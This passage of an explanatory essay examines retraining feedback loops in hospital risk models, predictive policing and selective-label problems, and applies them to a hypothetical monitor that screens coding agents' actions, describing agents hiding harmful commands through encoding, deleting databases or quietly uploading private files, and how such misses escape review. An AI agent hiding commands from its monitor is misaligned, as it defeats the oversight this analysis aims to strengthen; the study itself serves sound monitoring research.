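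A tenfold increase in saved lives thus added relatively little harm, which suggests that something else caused part of the initial drop. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model rated as safe, so they changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive. If 10% of patients die, then among every 1,000 patients, successful treatment at the lowest rate, 5%, changes four or five deaths into survivals, and neglect changes about four survivals into deaths. The neglected patients looked healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of recorded deaths has to flag many more healthy-looking patients to include them. The assumed neglect may therefore have contributed as much as successful treatment to the large loss at the 5% rate.

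*AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly classifies) after one retraining. The figures above are at the upper end of this range. Excluding patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction restored only some of the lost performance.

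One model can also damage the data used to train another. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues introduced a model that predicts kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. At an effective intervention rate of 50%, interventions prompted by the kidney model prevented 185 of those 404 deaths, and the new model's false positive rate was 46% instead of 37%. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) use data from King's College Hospital in London to show that existing warning systems can also distort the evaluation of new models. If an organisation replaces its monitor with one from another supplier, the old monitor may therefore still affect how the new one is trained and evaluated.

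The best evidence from a working system concerns CHARTwatch. Since October 2020, it has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes its launch. Before deciding whether to retrain CHARTwatch, the hospital's researchers studied how much it had influenced its own data. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, reports the results.

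The team surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. An expected alert probably changes little, because the clinician already knows that the patient is in danger, so perhaps only a third of the alerts had much chance of influencing the outcome. The researchers then simulated retraining with several effective intervention rates, of which 10% was the closest to what they had observed. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. If each loss were close to 2%, five retrainings could lower the AUC by nearly 10%.

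This is much less than the loss of almost 10% that Vaid and colleagues found after one retraining, even though the effective intervention rate was twice as high. Their assumption about neglect may explain some of the difference, and the hospitals, patients and outcomes also differed. The CHARTwatch figure is more relevant to practice because it starts from what clinicians did, but it comes from only 100 alerts at one hospital, and the retraining was simulated. Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may reduce the problem.

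Routine performance data would not easily settle the question. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. After several stable years, actual readmissions may have begun to fall below the predicted number. Davis and colleagues point out that care could have improved or the model could have become less accurate.

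The other model predicts suicidal behaviour. The number of patients that staff had to screen for each true case rose from a typical 19 to 136, but only because the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group, the number was 22. Davis and colleagues list biased feedback from a model's own effects as an unsolved problem in updating. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* models how successful treatment can change the measured AUC of an unchanged model.

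### When the label is an opinion

Unlike these hospital models, a monitor of coding agents judges an action that an agent has already taken or proposed, and the company trains it on the reviewer's opinion of that action. Vaid and colleagues note that a model that diagnoses a patient's present condition can't invert its own labels, because treatment doesn't change what the patient had at the time. Similarly, blocking an attempt to delete a database doesn't make the attempt harmless, so a correct flag won't look like a false alarm as long as reviewers label the action itself.

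The company could lose this advantage by taking its labels from a log of actual damage, where a blocked deletion would appear as an action that caused no harm. The next monitor, trained on those labels, would rate such commands as safe, just as Liley and colleagues' second score rates the dangerous drug as safe.

Error amplification carries over more directly. The trust parameter becomes the chance that a reviewer defers to a wrong verdict, and the wrong label no longer depends on what later happens to a patient. Both misses and false alarms can spread, because reviewers can defer to either. Adam and colleagues say their results for false positives apply equally to misses if misses are the errors that change labels.

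Suppose the company's reviewers approve all 20 of the harmful actions that the monitor misses each day. Only 80 actions are then recorded as harmful, all of them flagged, so the miss rate appears to be zero. Engineers willing to accept a miss rate of 20% might raise the threshold to reduce false alarms until the monitor missed 16 of those 80. Along with the original 20, it would then miss 36 of the 100 harmful actions. Keeping the number of daily flags constant would avoid this mistake, but retraining could still teach the monitor to give lower scores to actions like the ones it missed.

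The most successful remedy in the 2020 simulations doesn't transfer well to the coding-agent company. In the simulations, the false labels were all among patients for whom the model had predicted death, so engineers could drop that group and keep most of the data. The company's most dangerous labels are among the actions that the monitor did not flag. Dropping those actions would remove 98% of the data and leave false alarms as the only examples of harmless behaviour. Keeping them would leave only 20 wrong labels in 10,000, or 0.2%, but those 20 are a fifth of all the harmful actions the monitor could have learned from. Unlike a hospital, the company can still correct such labels later, because the commands remain in the log.

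## Feedback loops in predictive policing and in review queues

The wrong labels in the hospital simulations came from decisions doctors made after seeing a prediction. With selection feedback, some cases never reach a person. The best-studied example is predictive policing, in which software assigns patrols based on past crime records. Those records include only crimes that someone reported or an officer found, and officers find more crime where they patrol more.

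### How all patrols can end up in one district

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, marked with its district. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district marked on it. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball for that district. The aim is to patrol each district in proportion to its share of crime.

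Suppose the officer finds a crime on half of all visits to either district, and the urn starts with two balls for each. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | District patrolled | Crime found? | Balls afterwards | Chance of patrolling A next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | 3 A, 2 B | 60% |
| 2 | A | No | 3 A, 2 B | 60% |
| 3 | A | Yes | 4 A, 2 B | 67% |
| 4 | B | Yes | 4 A, 3 B | 57% |
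| 5 | A | Yes | 5 A, 3 B | 63% |

The districts have equal crime, but A is now ahead. B may catch up, but each new ball changes the shares less as the urn fills, so the shares eventually settle. They settle at random values, with odds that depend only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with two balls for each district, there is a 31% chance that one district will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. The officer records every discovery correctly but never learns that the districts have equal crime.

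If the crime rates differ, the long-run result is certain. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When B has a share x of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is also for B is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

At x = 50%, this chance is 52.4%, which is B's true share of the crime. At x = 52.4% it is 54.8%, and at x = 90% it is 90.8%. The chance is always higher than B's current share, so that share tends to keep rising, even past 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B will eventually get all the patrols with probability 1, although A has nearly as much crime.

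This can take a very long time. Starting from 50 balls each, B would typically need more than a trillion recorded crimes to reach 90% of the patrols, but only about 4,000 if it had twice as much crime as A. Giving old records less weight speeds the process up, because each new record then has more influence. PredPol, a widely used policing program, does this, so when Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, they gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The busier district had 56.7% of the two districts' estimated drug crime, but its share of patrols moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

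### Why residents' reports help but do not solve the problem

Residents report crimes in both districts wherever the officer is, so neither district can disappear from the records. Ensign and colleagues calculate where the urn settles if reports match the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries. For the two Oakland districts, their formula gives the busier one about 60% of the patrols, instead of the 56.7% that would match its share of crime. That is far better than 100% but still too high, because the officer's own discoveries still come mainly from the district they visit more. If one district had twice as much crime as the other, it would get 73% of the patrols instead of 67%.

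### Correcting for where the patrols went

Suppose the officer goes to A on 900 of 1,000 days and to B on the other 100, and finds a crime on 10% of visits to each. The records will list 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by the number of visits gives the same rate for both.

The same idea works for the urn. Let p be the chance that the officer patrols A, and let λA and λB be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each district. The officer finds an average of p × λA crimes a day in A and (1 − p) × λB in B. If each discovery in A counts as 1/p crimes and each one in B as 1/(1 − p), the averages become λA and λB, the true rates.

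Ensign and colleagues get the same ratio by discarding records. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball names the other district. The chances of adding a ball are then:

For A: p × λA × (1 − p)

For B: (1 − p) × λB × p

Both expressions contain the factor p(1 − p), so balls for A and B arrive in the ratio λA to λB. In the example, about 9 of A's 90 crimes and 9 of B's 10 would stay on record.

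A police force could filter its records this way without changing the software that uses them. In year-long simulations of PredPol, patrol allocation fluctuated widely without the filter. With the filter, it stayed around the correct share, though it was still noisy. The correction depends on every district having some chance of a patrol, because if the officer never visits B, there are no discoveries there to count more heavily.

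### Simulations based on real cities

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared Oakland's police records with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

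The algorithm had only reproduced a bias already in the records. This does not demonstrate a loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to those records. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and other areas then kept widening. They assumed the 20% rather than measuring what patrols find.

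PredPol has said that it does not use drug offences or arrests to make predictions. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest. More importantly, if patrols find extra crime where the algorithm sends them, even initially representative records will become unrepresentative.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot mapping, which sends patrols where past crimes were densest. The simulation covered eight scenarios of 300 days each. With PredPol, the match between patrols and crime became more unequal across neighbourhoods over time in all eight. With hot-spot mapping, this happened in six scenarios when the maps used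 one month of records, but in three when they used a year. Keeping old records also slowed the damage in Adam and colleagues' hospital simulations.

PredPol was nevertheless fairer and more accurate on average than hot-spot mapping in most scenarios. The loop was also less regular than in the urn model, and sometimes weakened for a while when the real pattern of crime changed. The racial bias varied too. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white ones when it used all crimes. Semsar and colleagues treated police records as a complete list of crimes and assumed that patrols do not prevent any.

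Residents' crime reports can mislead the software even without a feedback loop. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 people. The share of victims who reported the crime to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. Usaquén had the highest share of residents who had been victims of crime but the lowest reporting rate. A model like PredPol's, trained only on reported crimes, predicted only 20% as many hot spots there as there really were, but 126% as many in Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime.

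The researchers then divided the predictions by each district's reporting rate. This brought the number of predicted hot spots in each district closer to the true number, but their locations were still often wrong. The simulation did not include patrols, so it tested only the quality of the reports. It shows that the urn model's assumption that residents report crime equally everywhere is optimistic.

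### What deployed systems show

These simulations cannot show whether real patrols find enough extra crime to drive a loop. The best-known field experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, an algorithm and a human analyst each mapped 20 small areas to patrol, and officers received one of the two maps at random without knowing which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested on the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Total arrests did not rise on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the target areas were about twice as high as on the analysts' days. The algorithm's areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

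The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' choices did, but it is a weak test of the feedback loop. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crimes, not arrests, so the extra arrests did not feed back into it. Days using the algorithm's map also alternated with days using the analysts' map in the same divisions, so any change that patrols caused in the crime records could have affected both maps. Akpinar and colleagues describe the researchers as affiliated with PredPol.

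Patrols may also discover very little crime. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones during a field experiment in Pittsburgh, while officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. The experiment's report, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), explains that the software predicted offences whose reporting depends relatively little on whether police are nearby.

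The most direct evidence on feedback comes from a large American city that used PredPol. In November 2019 the city added two kinds of burglary to the crimes the software predicted, which changed the areas that officers saw on their maps. PredPol kept calculating the old areas in the background, so *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) could compare areas that officers were told to patrol with similar areas that the software had selected but no longer showed them. Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 patrol areas. Weaker evidence suggests that recorded traffic incidents rose, probably because patrolling officers noticed more of them.

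The direction of the loop depends on the kind of crime. If patrols prevent burglaries, fewer burglaries enter the records and later predictions for that area fall, which is the opposite of the runaway effect. If patrols mainly uncover offences that nobody would have reported, predictions rise. The city's software used the serious crimes and not the traffic incidents, so its loop may well have been self-correcting. But patrols also increased racial disparities in arrests, so a stable loop is not necessarily fair. None of these field studies followed a system's predictions through repeated updates, so the runaway loop has been proved in a model and reproduced in simulations, but not yet observed in practice.

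### When reviewers see only flagged actions

Nearly all the labels in a review queue come from cases the monitor selected, so a queue can resemble the urn without residents' reports more closely than most police forces do. Suppose the coding-agent company cuts costs by showing its reviewers only the 179 actions flagged each day. Even if the reviewers label all 179 correctly, they won't see the monitor's 20 misses, which are among the 9,821 unflagged actions.

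The effect on the next monitor depends on what the engineers do with those unread actions. If they label them harmless because nobody objected, the training data will gain 20 harmful actions labelled "harmless" every day. Reviewers who deferred completely would have produced the same labels. If the engineers leave the unread actions out, the data will contain no false labels, but also nothing that could correct the misses.

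Different kinds of harmful action then correspond to districts. Suppose there are again 80 plain and 20 encoded harmful commands, and the monitor flags 76 of the plain ones and four of the encoded ones. Encoded commands make up 20% of the harmful commands but only 5% of those on record. Engineers who set their priorities from the record will concentrate on plain commands, and the next monitor may improve mainly on those.

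This gap can close without outside help. Four encoded commands a day provide about 120 correct labels a month, and the next monitor may learn enough from them to recognise the rest. The danger is greatest for a kind of harmful action that the monitor never flags and that looks unlike anything it does flag, because it would produce no labels however long the company kept retraining.

The queue also corrects errors unevenly, because reviewers see false alarms but not misses. The 99 false alarms they clear each day train the monitor to flag fewer similar actions. Suppose the next version cuts false alarms from 99 to 40 but also stops flagging five harmful actions that resemble them. The miss rate rises from 20% to 25%, and the five newly missed actions no longer reach anyone who could correct the error. Reviewers now see 115 actions, 75 of them harmful, so precision rises from 45% to 65% and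 the agents appear to be causing slightly less harm.

Complaints from customers and staff can serve the same purpose as residents' reports, because people make them whether or not the monitor flagged the action. But they will be as uneven as crime reports in Bogotá. Someone will quickly report a deleted database, while a quiet upload of private files may go unreported for months. A monitor trained on complaints would therefore improve most at detecting the most visible kinds of harm.

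### The selective labels problem

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, which arises when an earlier decision determines which cases receive a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with a bail example from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). A court wants to predict whether a defendant would miss the trial or commit another crime if released, but it can observe the outcome only for defendants the judge releases.

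A similar problem in medicine is verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. When only some patients go on to have the definitive test, estimates of the first test's accuracy can be wrong. A review queue that contains only flagged actions is an extreme case, because every labelled action was flagged and the monitor's measured miss rate is therefore always zero. The measured rate is also zero when reviewers approve every miss.

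Statistical methods can correct for unrepresentative samples, but De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that they often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. The urn correction helps explain why, because it divides each discovery by the chance of a patrol, and an unflagged action in this queue has no chance of review.

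The company has one advantage over a court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a judge may act on information that is not in the data, so released and jailed defendants may differ in ways that nobody recorded. The monitor's selection rule, by contrast, is a threshold on a stored score, so the company knows exactly which actions lack labels and why, though not which of them are harmful.

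Courts have a different advantage, because they have many judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a strict judge may jail a defendant whom a lenient one would have released. If courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, the lenient judges' cases can supply some of the outcome data missing from the strict judges' cases. A single monitor with a single threshold provides no such variation. The company would have to create it, for example by adding a second monitor that selects different actions or by reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions.

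*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulates a child-abuse hotline where outcomes are known only for the calls that workers choose to investigate. Every method tested did worse under this restriction, except a model trained to predict the workers' own decisions, which are recorded for every call. Predicting past decisions is another way to avoid missing labels, but it would not help the company. Each new monitor would be trained to copy the old one's flags, so it would have complete data but repeat all 20 misses.

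### Missing labels and mistaken judgement

The policing model does not require any deference. The urn determines where the officer goes, but the officer judges correctly what they find there, and the system fails only because some information is never collected. The model therefore explains how a monitor's errors can go uncorrected even when its reviewers are excellent, but not how reviewers' judgement changes. Policing and review also differ in deterrence, since a patrol can prevent a burglary, but reading a command after an agent has run it does not make the agent's next command safer unless the company also changes the agent.

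The two problems also need different remedies. Training reviewers to be more sceptical does not help them catch the 20 harmful actions that never reach them. Showing them every action removes the selection feedback, but the labels will improve only as far as the reviewers can recognise what the monitor missed. If they miss 80% of the harmful actions that the monitor missed, they will correct four of the 20 labels and leave the other 16 as "harmless".

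## Where the loop settles when both sides adapt

The policing and hospital simulations retrain the software many times but keep people's habits mostly fixed. In a real review system, the quality of people's decisions depends on the monitor they use, and those decisions shape the next monitor. Sühr and colleagues developed their model to work out where this process ends.

### Improvement, decline and stable points

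They measure the quality of every answer, whether from software or a person, by how close it is to the right one. A *collaborative characteristic function* gives the average quality of people's decisions for each level of model quality. They assume the firm has enough data to reproduce those decisions perfectly, so the quality of people's decisions in one round becomes the quality of the model in the next.

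Suppose people using a model that scores 80% make decisions that score 85%. The next model, trained on those decisions, then scores 85%, and people might raise that to 88%. The gains shrink until people make the model's answers neither better nor worse on average. At this *stable point*, further rounds of review and retraining no longer change performance. Sühr and colleagues prove that quality never falls if people never make any model's answers worse, and never rises if people never improve them. In both cases, quality eventually reaches a stable point.

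The same firm could improve or decline depending on how good its first model is. Suppose its staff would turn a 60% model into 55% decisions but an 80% model into 85% decisions. If the function has no jumps, then somewhere in between, say at 70%, their decisions must be exactly as good as the model. With the same staff and training method, the firm will then improve if it launches at 72% and decline if it launches at 68%.

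The firm can see how often people change the model's answers, but not whether the changes are right. Each new model matches the previous round's decisions perfectly, whether or not those decisions were right. When the changes stop, the firm knows it has reached a stable point, but not whether it is a good one. Measured accuracy doesn't settle the question, because labels influenced by the model can inflate it. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes a simulation in which a model's predictions gradually replaced the true values in an artificial dataset. When users accepted every prediction and followed it exactly, the measured error shrank towards zero.

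Perfect learning is a strong assumption. If people raise a model from 80% to 85% but the next model reaches only 79%, quality will fall even though people improve every model they receive. As Sühr and colleagues acknowledge, average quality also doesn't capture how people may respond differently to two equally good models. For example, reviewers have a much better chance of catching 20 plain commands that a monitor missed than 20 encoded ones.

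### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem to estimate part of such a function. People see 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and try to pack the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit. This is hard for people, but a computer can find the best answer, so the researchers could score every decision against it.

In the study, 1,408 people in Britain each solved 10 problems, with up to three minutes for each. The researchers excluded people who had reloaded the page or used the back button, which left 1,289 for the analysis. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models whose solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the maximum value.

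People with the weakest model reached 89.4%, above the model's own 72%. People with the best model reached 92.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's 92%. The researchers therefore estimate that repeated retraining would settle at around 92%. If results for other models fall on a straight line between these two, a 72% model would reach 89% after one retraining and 92% after only two.

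This is encouraging, but the task made it easy for people to correct the model. A comparable group working alone reached 90.9%, so people hardly needed its help. The screen also showed the value of their own solution next to that of the suggestion, yet people sometimes submitted the worse of the two. They followed better models more often, but when they rejected a better model's suggestion, their own solution was more likely to be worse. In groups without suggestions, bonuses of up to £0.20 per percentage point made no measurable difference to performance. A reviewer looking at an encoded command has no displayed values to compare, so the function for that task could well fall below the model's own quality.

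Sühr and colleagues also did not run the loop itself. They trained all six models on optimal solutions, because training each model on people's decisions would have required a sequence of experiments. Their estimate of the stable point, 92%, is the quality of the best model they tested, so the true value could be somewhat higher. When they counted only perfectly solved problems, people improved on all six models and no stable point appeared.

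### A recurrence for a new kind of harm

A simple calculation shows how deference affects the speed of correction. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the coding agents start hiding harmful commands in a new way, and the monitor misses a share *m* of them. Reviewers see every action. With probability *d* they defer to the monitor, and otherwise they judge for themselves and miss a harmful action with probability *h*. If the next monitor misses the same share of these actions as the reviewers did, its miss rate is

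m′ = dm + (1 − d)h

Suppose the monitor misses 90% of the new commands and a reviewer who judges independently misses 20%.

| | Reviewers defer half the time (d = 0.5) | Reviewers defer 95% of the time (d = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement on these harmful actions | 63% | 96% |
| Monitor's miss rate at the start | 90% | 90% |
| After one retraining | 55% | 87% |
| After two | 38% | 83% |
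| After three | 29% | 80% |

The agreement figures are based on the assumption that a reviewer who doesn't defer makes errors independently of the monitor. The monitor at the company with 96% agreement improves much more slowly, even though it would seem to be the better one.

Subtracting *h* from both sides gives m′ − h = d(m − h), so each retraining multiplies the gap between the monitor's miss rate and that of the reviewers' own judgement by *d*. At d = 0.95, the monitor needs about 41 retrainings to reach a miss rate of 29%, which takes more than three years if the company retrains monthly. With further retraining, the rate approaches 20%. In this calculation, a constant rate of deference slows correction but does not make errors grow. The miss rate stays at 90% only if everyone always defers.

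### Why retraining often converges

The recurrence is a simple case of performative prediction. The harmful actions don't change, but the labels depend on the current model, and the same mathematics of retraining applies. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if it is the best model for the data it generates. The firm then has no reason to replace the model when it retrains, although a different model might generate different data and do better.

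A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), sets out when retraining is sure to reach a single stable point. The training loss must have one clear minimum (strong convexity) and change smoothly with the data, and the data must not respond too strongly to the model. The last condition is

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data. For the recurrence with a squared-error loss, ε is *d* and γ/β is 1, so the condition is d < 1. If any of the assumptions fails, the guarantee no longer holds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that acting on a threshold makes the data jump, so a stable point may not exist. The hospital risk score that swung between 50% and 10% was an example.

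*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining when the model strongly influences outcomes. If outcomes also have a part that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls a stable signal, suitably controlled retraining can still find it. For example, if a platform's ranking accounts for 90% of a click and the item's quality for 10%, retraining can eventually settle on quality. In the recurrence, the stable signal is the reviewers' own judgement, including their mistakes, so the monitor's miss rate settles at 20% rather than zero.

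Hardt also shows that keeping old data slows correction when those data contain the model's errors. Suppose the company starts with one month of labels, in which 90% of those for the new commands are wrong, and adds a month of labels before each retraining. After a year at d = 0.95, the miss rate would be 58% if each monitor learned only from the latest month, but 83% if it learned from everything. At d = 0.5, the figures would be 20% and 42%. Keeping old records helped in Adam and colleagues' hospital simulations because the oldest ones were correct. Whether a company should keep its old labels therefore depends on how accurate they are compared with the new ones.

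### What makes errors grow

Errors can grow if retraining adds new ones in the same direction. Suppose engineers raise the monitor's threshold slightly after every update to reduce false alarms, so that each version misses 5% of the harmful actions that reviewers labelled correctly. A monitor that starts with the reviewers' miss rate of 20% will get worse until it misses 28% at d = 0.5 and 61% at d = 0.95. The false deaths in Adam and colleagues' simulations were errors of this kind.

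Rising deference can stop correction before it is complete. Hardt studied language models trained on a mixture of real text and their own output, which follow the same equation. The initial error disappears only if the shares of independent data, added up over all rounds, grow without limit. Suppose the share of decisions that reviewers make independently falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. This sum grows without limit, so the monitor's miss rate still approaches 20% and reaches 26% after ten rounds. If the share halves every time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, the sum never exceeds 1 and the miss rate levels off at about 40%. Reviewers end up deferring on nearly every decision in both cases, but in the second they do so before the monitor has learned enough from them.

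If reviewers lose skill, the monitor may improve at first and then get worse. Suppose half of them defer to the monitor, and the miss rate of those who judge independently starts at 20% and rises by 5 percentage points a round. The monitor's miss rate falls from 90% to 35% in three rounds, stays there for one more round and then starts to rise. Doctors at the Polish colonoscopy centres may have lost skill in a similar way.

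Reviewers' own judgement can also move towards the monitor's, as people's first answers did in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment. Suppose the reviewers' independent miss rate closes a tenth of its gap with the monitor's in each round. The two rates meet at 32% when d = 0.5, but at 67% when d = 0.95, because the monitor's miss rate stays high for longer and has more time to influence the reviewers. Any shared miss rate is a stable point in this version, so the final rate depends on the starting rates.

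With selective review, errors can grow even if reviewers' habits never change. Suppose reviewers see only flagged actions and engineers label all the others harmless. At d = 0.5 and h = 0.2, reviewers wrongly clear 10% of correct flags, so the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches falls by a tenth each round. A monitor that catches 80% at the start catches 28% after ten rounds. At d = 0.95, it still catches 72%, because reviewers who usually defer rarely clear its correct flags. Reviewers who are more independent do more damage here because the company records their mistakes but never gives them a chance to correct the monitor's misses.

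Leaving unread cases out of the training data isn't safe either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that fits a lender whose applicants would all repay. The lender's crude model has a single setting, which raises the scores of 10% of applicants and lowers those of the other 90%. Training on data from everyone would push the setting to its minimum. But the lender accepts only the 10%, and retraining once on their repayments alone pushes it to its maximum, even though the model doesn't affect anyone's behavior. The example is deliberately extreme, and most real models can adjust the scores of two groups separately.

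### Choosing the most common label

The recurrence assumes that the new monitor flags the same share of actions as the reviewers labelled harmful. Many classifiers instead favour the more common label, as the network in the face experiment did. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of pictures of women who are either doctors or nurses, with twice as many nurses and nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the likelier label calls all of them nurses. If people post its labels online and engineers train the next model on them, the bias grows. A model that labels a random two-thirds as nurses makes more mistakes but leaves the proportions unchanged.

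Suppose half of the coding-agent company's reviewers defer, and the monitor can't tell the new harmful commands apart from one another. After the first round, 55% of the labels for these commands are "harmless", so a monitor that picks the likelier label flags none of them. In the next round, 60% of the labels are "harmless", and the monitor continues to flag none of them in every later round. If the first monitor had missed 70% of the commands instead of 90%, only 45% of the labels would have been "harmless", and the next monitor would have flagged every one. With the same reviewers, the first monitor's miss rate can therefore determine whether later monitors catch all of these commands or none. Constant deference can make errors grow after all if the monitor always follows the majority. Flagging any action with at least a 30% chance of being harmful would have avoided the problem here,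 but it would have caused more false alarms elsewhere.

Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far bias can grow. They call the difference between a model's outputs and its training data, on a measure such as the share of nurses, the calibration error. If this error does not increase as the dataset grows, the total bias can never exceed

calibration error × (new human labels + new model labels) / new human labels

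If a label from a reviewer who defers counts as a model label, the multiplier is 2 at d = 0.5 and 20 at d = 0.95. In the example where each new monitor added up to 5 percentage points of misses, the limits on the increase would be 10 and 100 points, and the actual increases were about 8 and 41 points.

In their experiments, the initial calibration error mattered a great deal. They trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which showed dogs, then retrained it 90 times on a growing dataset. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy also improved because it had more data, so a company that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the bias.

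The second experiment used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, that share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Even a large share of human labels may therefore not prevent bias if each new model exaggerates the pattern in its data. Nobody reviewed the model's labels in these experiments, so they test retraining when humans defer completely to the model on part of the data, not how reviewers behave.

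### Blind spots without deference

Independence can also disappear when nobody defers. With d = 0, the recurrence becomes m′ = h, and the monitor takes on the reviewers' miss rate after one retraining. It may also take on their particular mistakes, depending on what kind they are.

Suppose the company's first monitor learned from a security firm's records of past attacks and catches 12 of the day's 20 encoded harmful commands. Reviewers work blind, but they don't recognise this kind of encoding and approve all 20, so 8 get past both. A new monitor trained only on the reviewers' labels learns that encoded commands are harmless, and all 20 get past both. Even though the reviewers labelled the commands blind, the new monitor lacks the knowledge that made the first one useful as a second check.

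Now suppose reviewers miss 20% of harmful actions at random because their attention slips. Each kind of harmful action still has the right label 80% of the time, so a monitor that picks the more likely label could catch them all. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in chess. They trained a model on games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When it nearly always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it reached a rating of about 1,500. Different players blunder in different positions, so choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to less variety in the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states the more general condition that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated.

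Following the majority also made the nurse bias grow. It removes errors if most labels for a kind of case are right, but spreads them to every case of that kind if most are wrong. Deference is dangerous partly because it can turn a minority of wrong labels into a majority.

Human errors are often systematic. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that people's labelling errors depend on the text, so models can learn them, unlike the random errors that researchers often add to data for testing. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by ambiguous cases, an annotator's consistent tendencies and momentary lapses. A monitor trained on many reviewers' labels can average out the lapses, and other reviewers can outvote one person's odd habits, but neither corrects a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

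A monitor can learn its reviewers' mistakes only if it can detect the pattern behind them. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for simple linear models. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but a model that learns from the first set ends up with an error of 3, and one that learns from the second ends up with 6. The result depends on whether the model can represent the supervisors' largest errors. For example, a monitor without access to the time can't learn that its reviewers make more mistakes late in the day, but if they approve anything encoded, it can easily learn that. A more capable monitor may therefore copy more of its reviewers' blind spots.

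Li and Cai prove that disagreement between supervisors contains no information about their common error, so comparing reviewers with each other will not reveal a blind spot they all share. Comparing reviewers with the monitor stops working once the monitor has learned the same mistake. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) warns that a quality check based on disagreements between the model and the annotators can overlook cases that both misread. Finding these errors requires some labels from a source that does not make the same mistakes.

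### Updates that upset reviewers' trust

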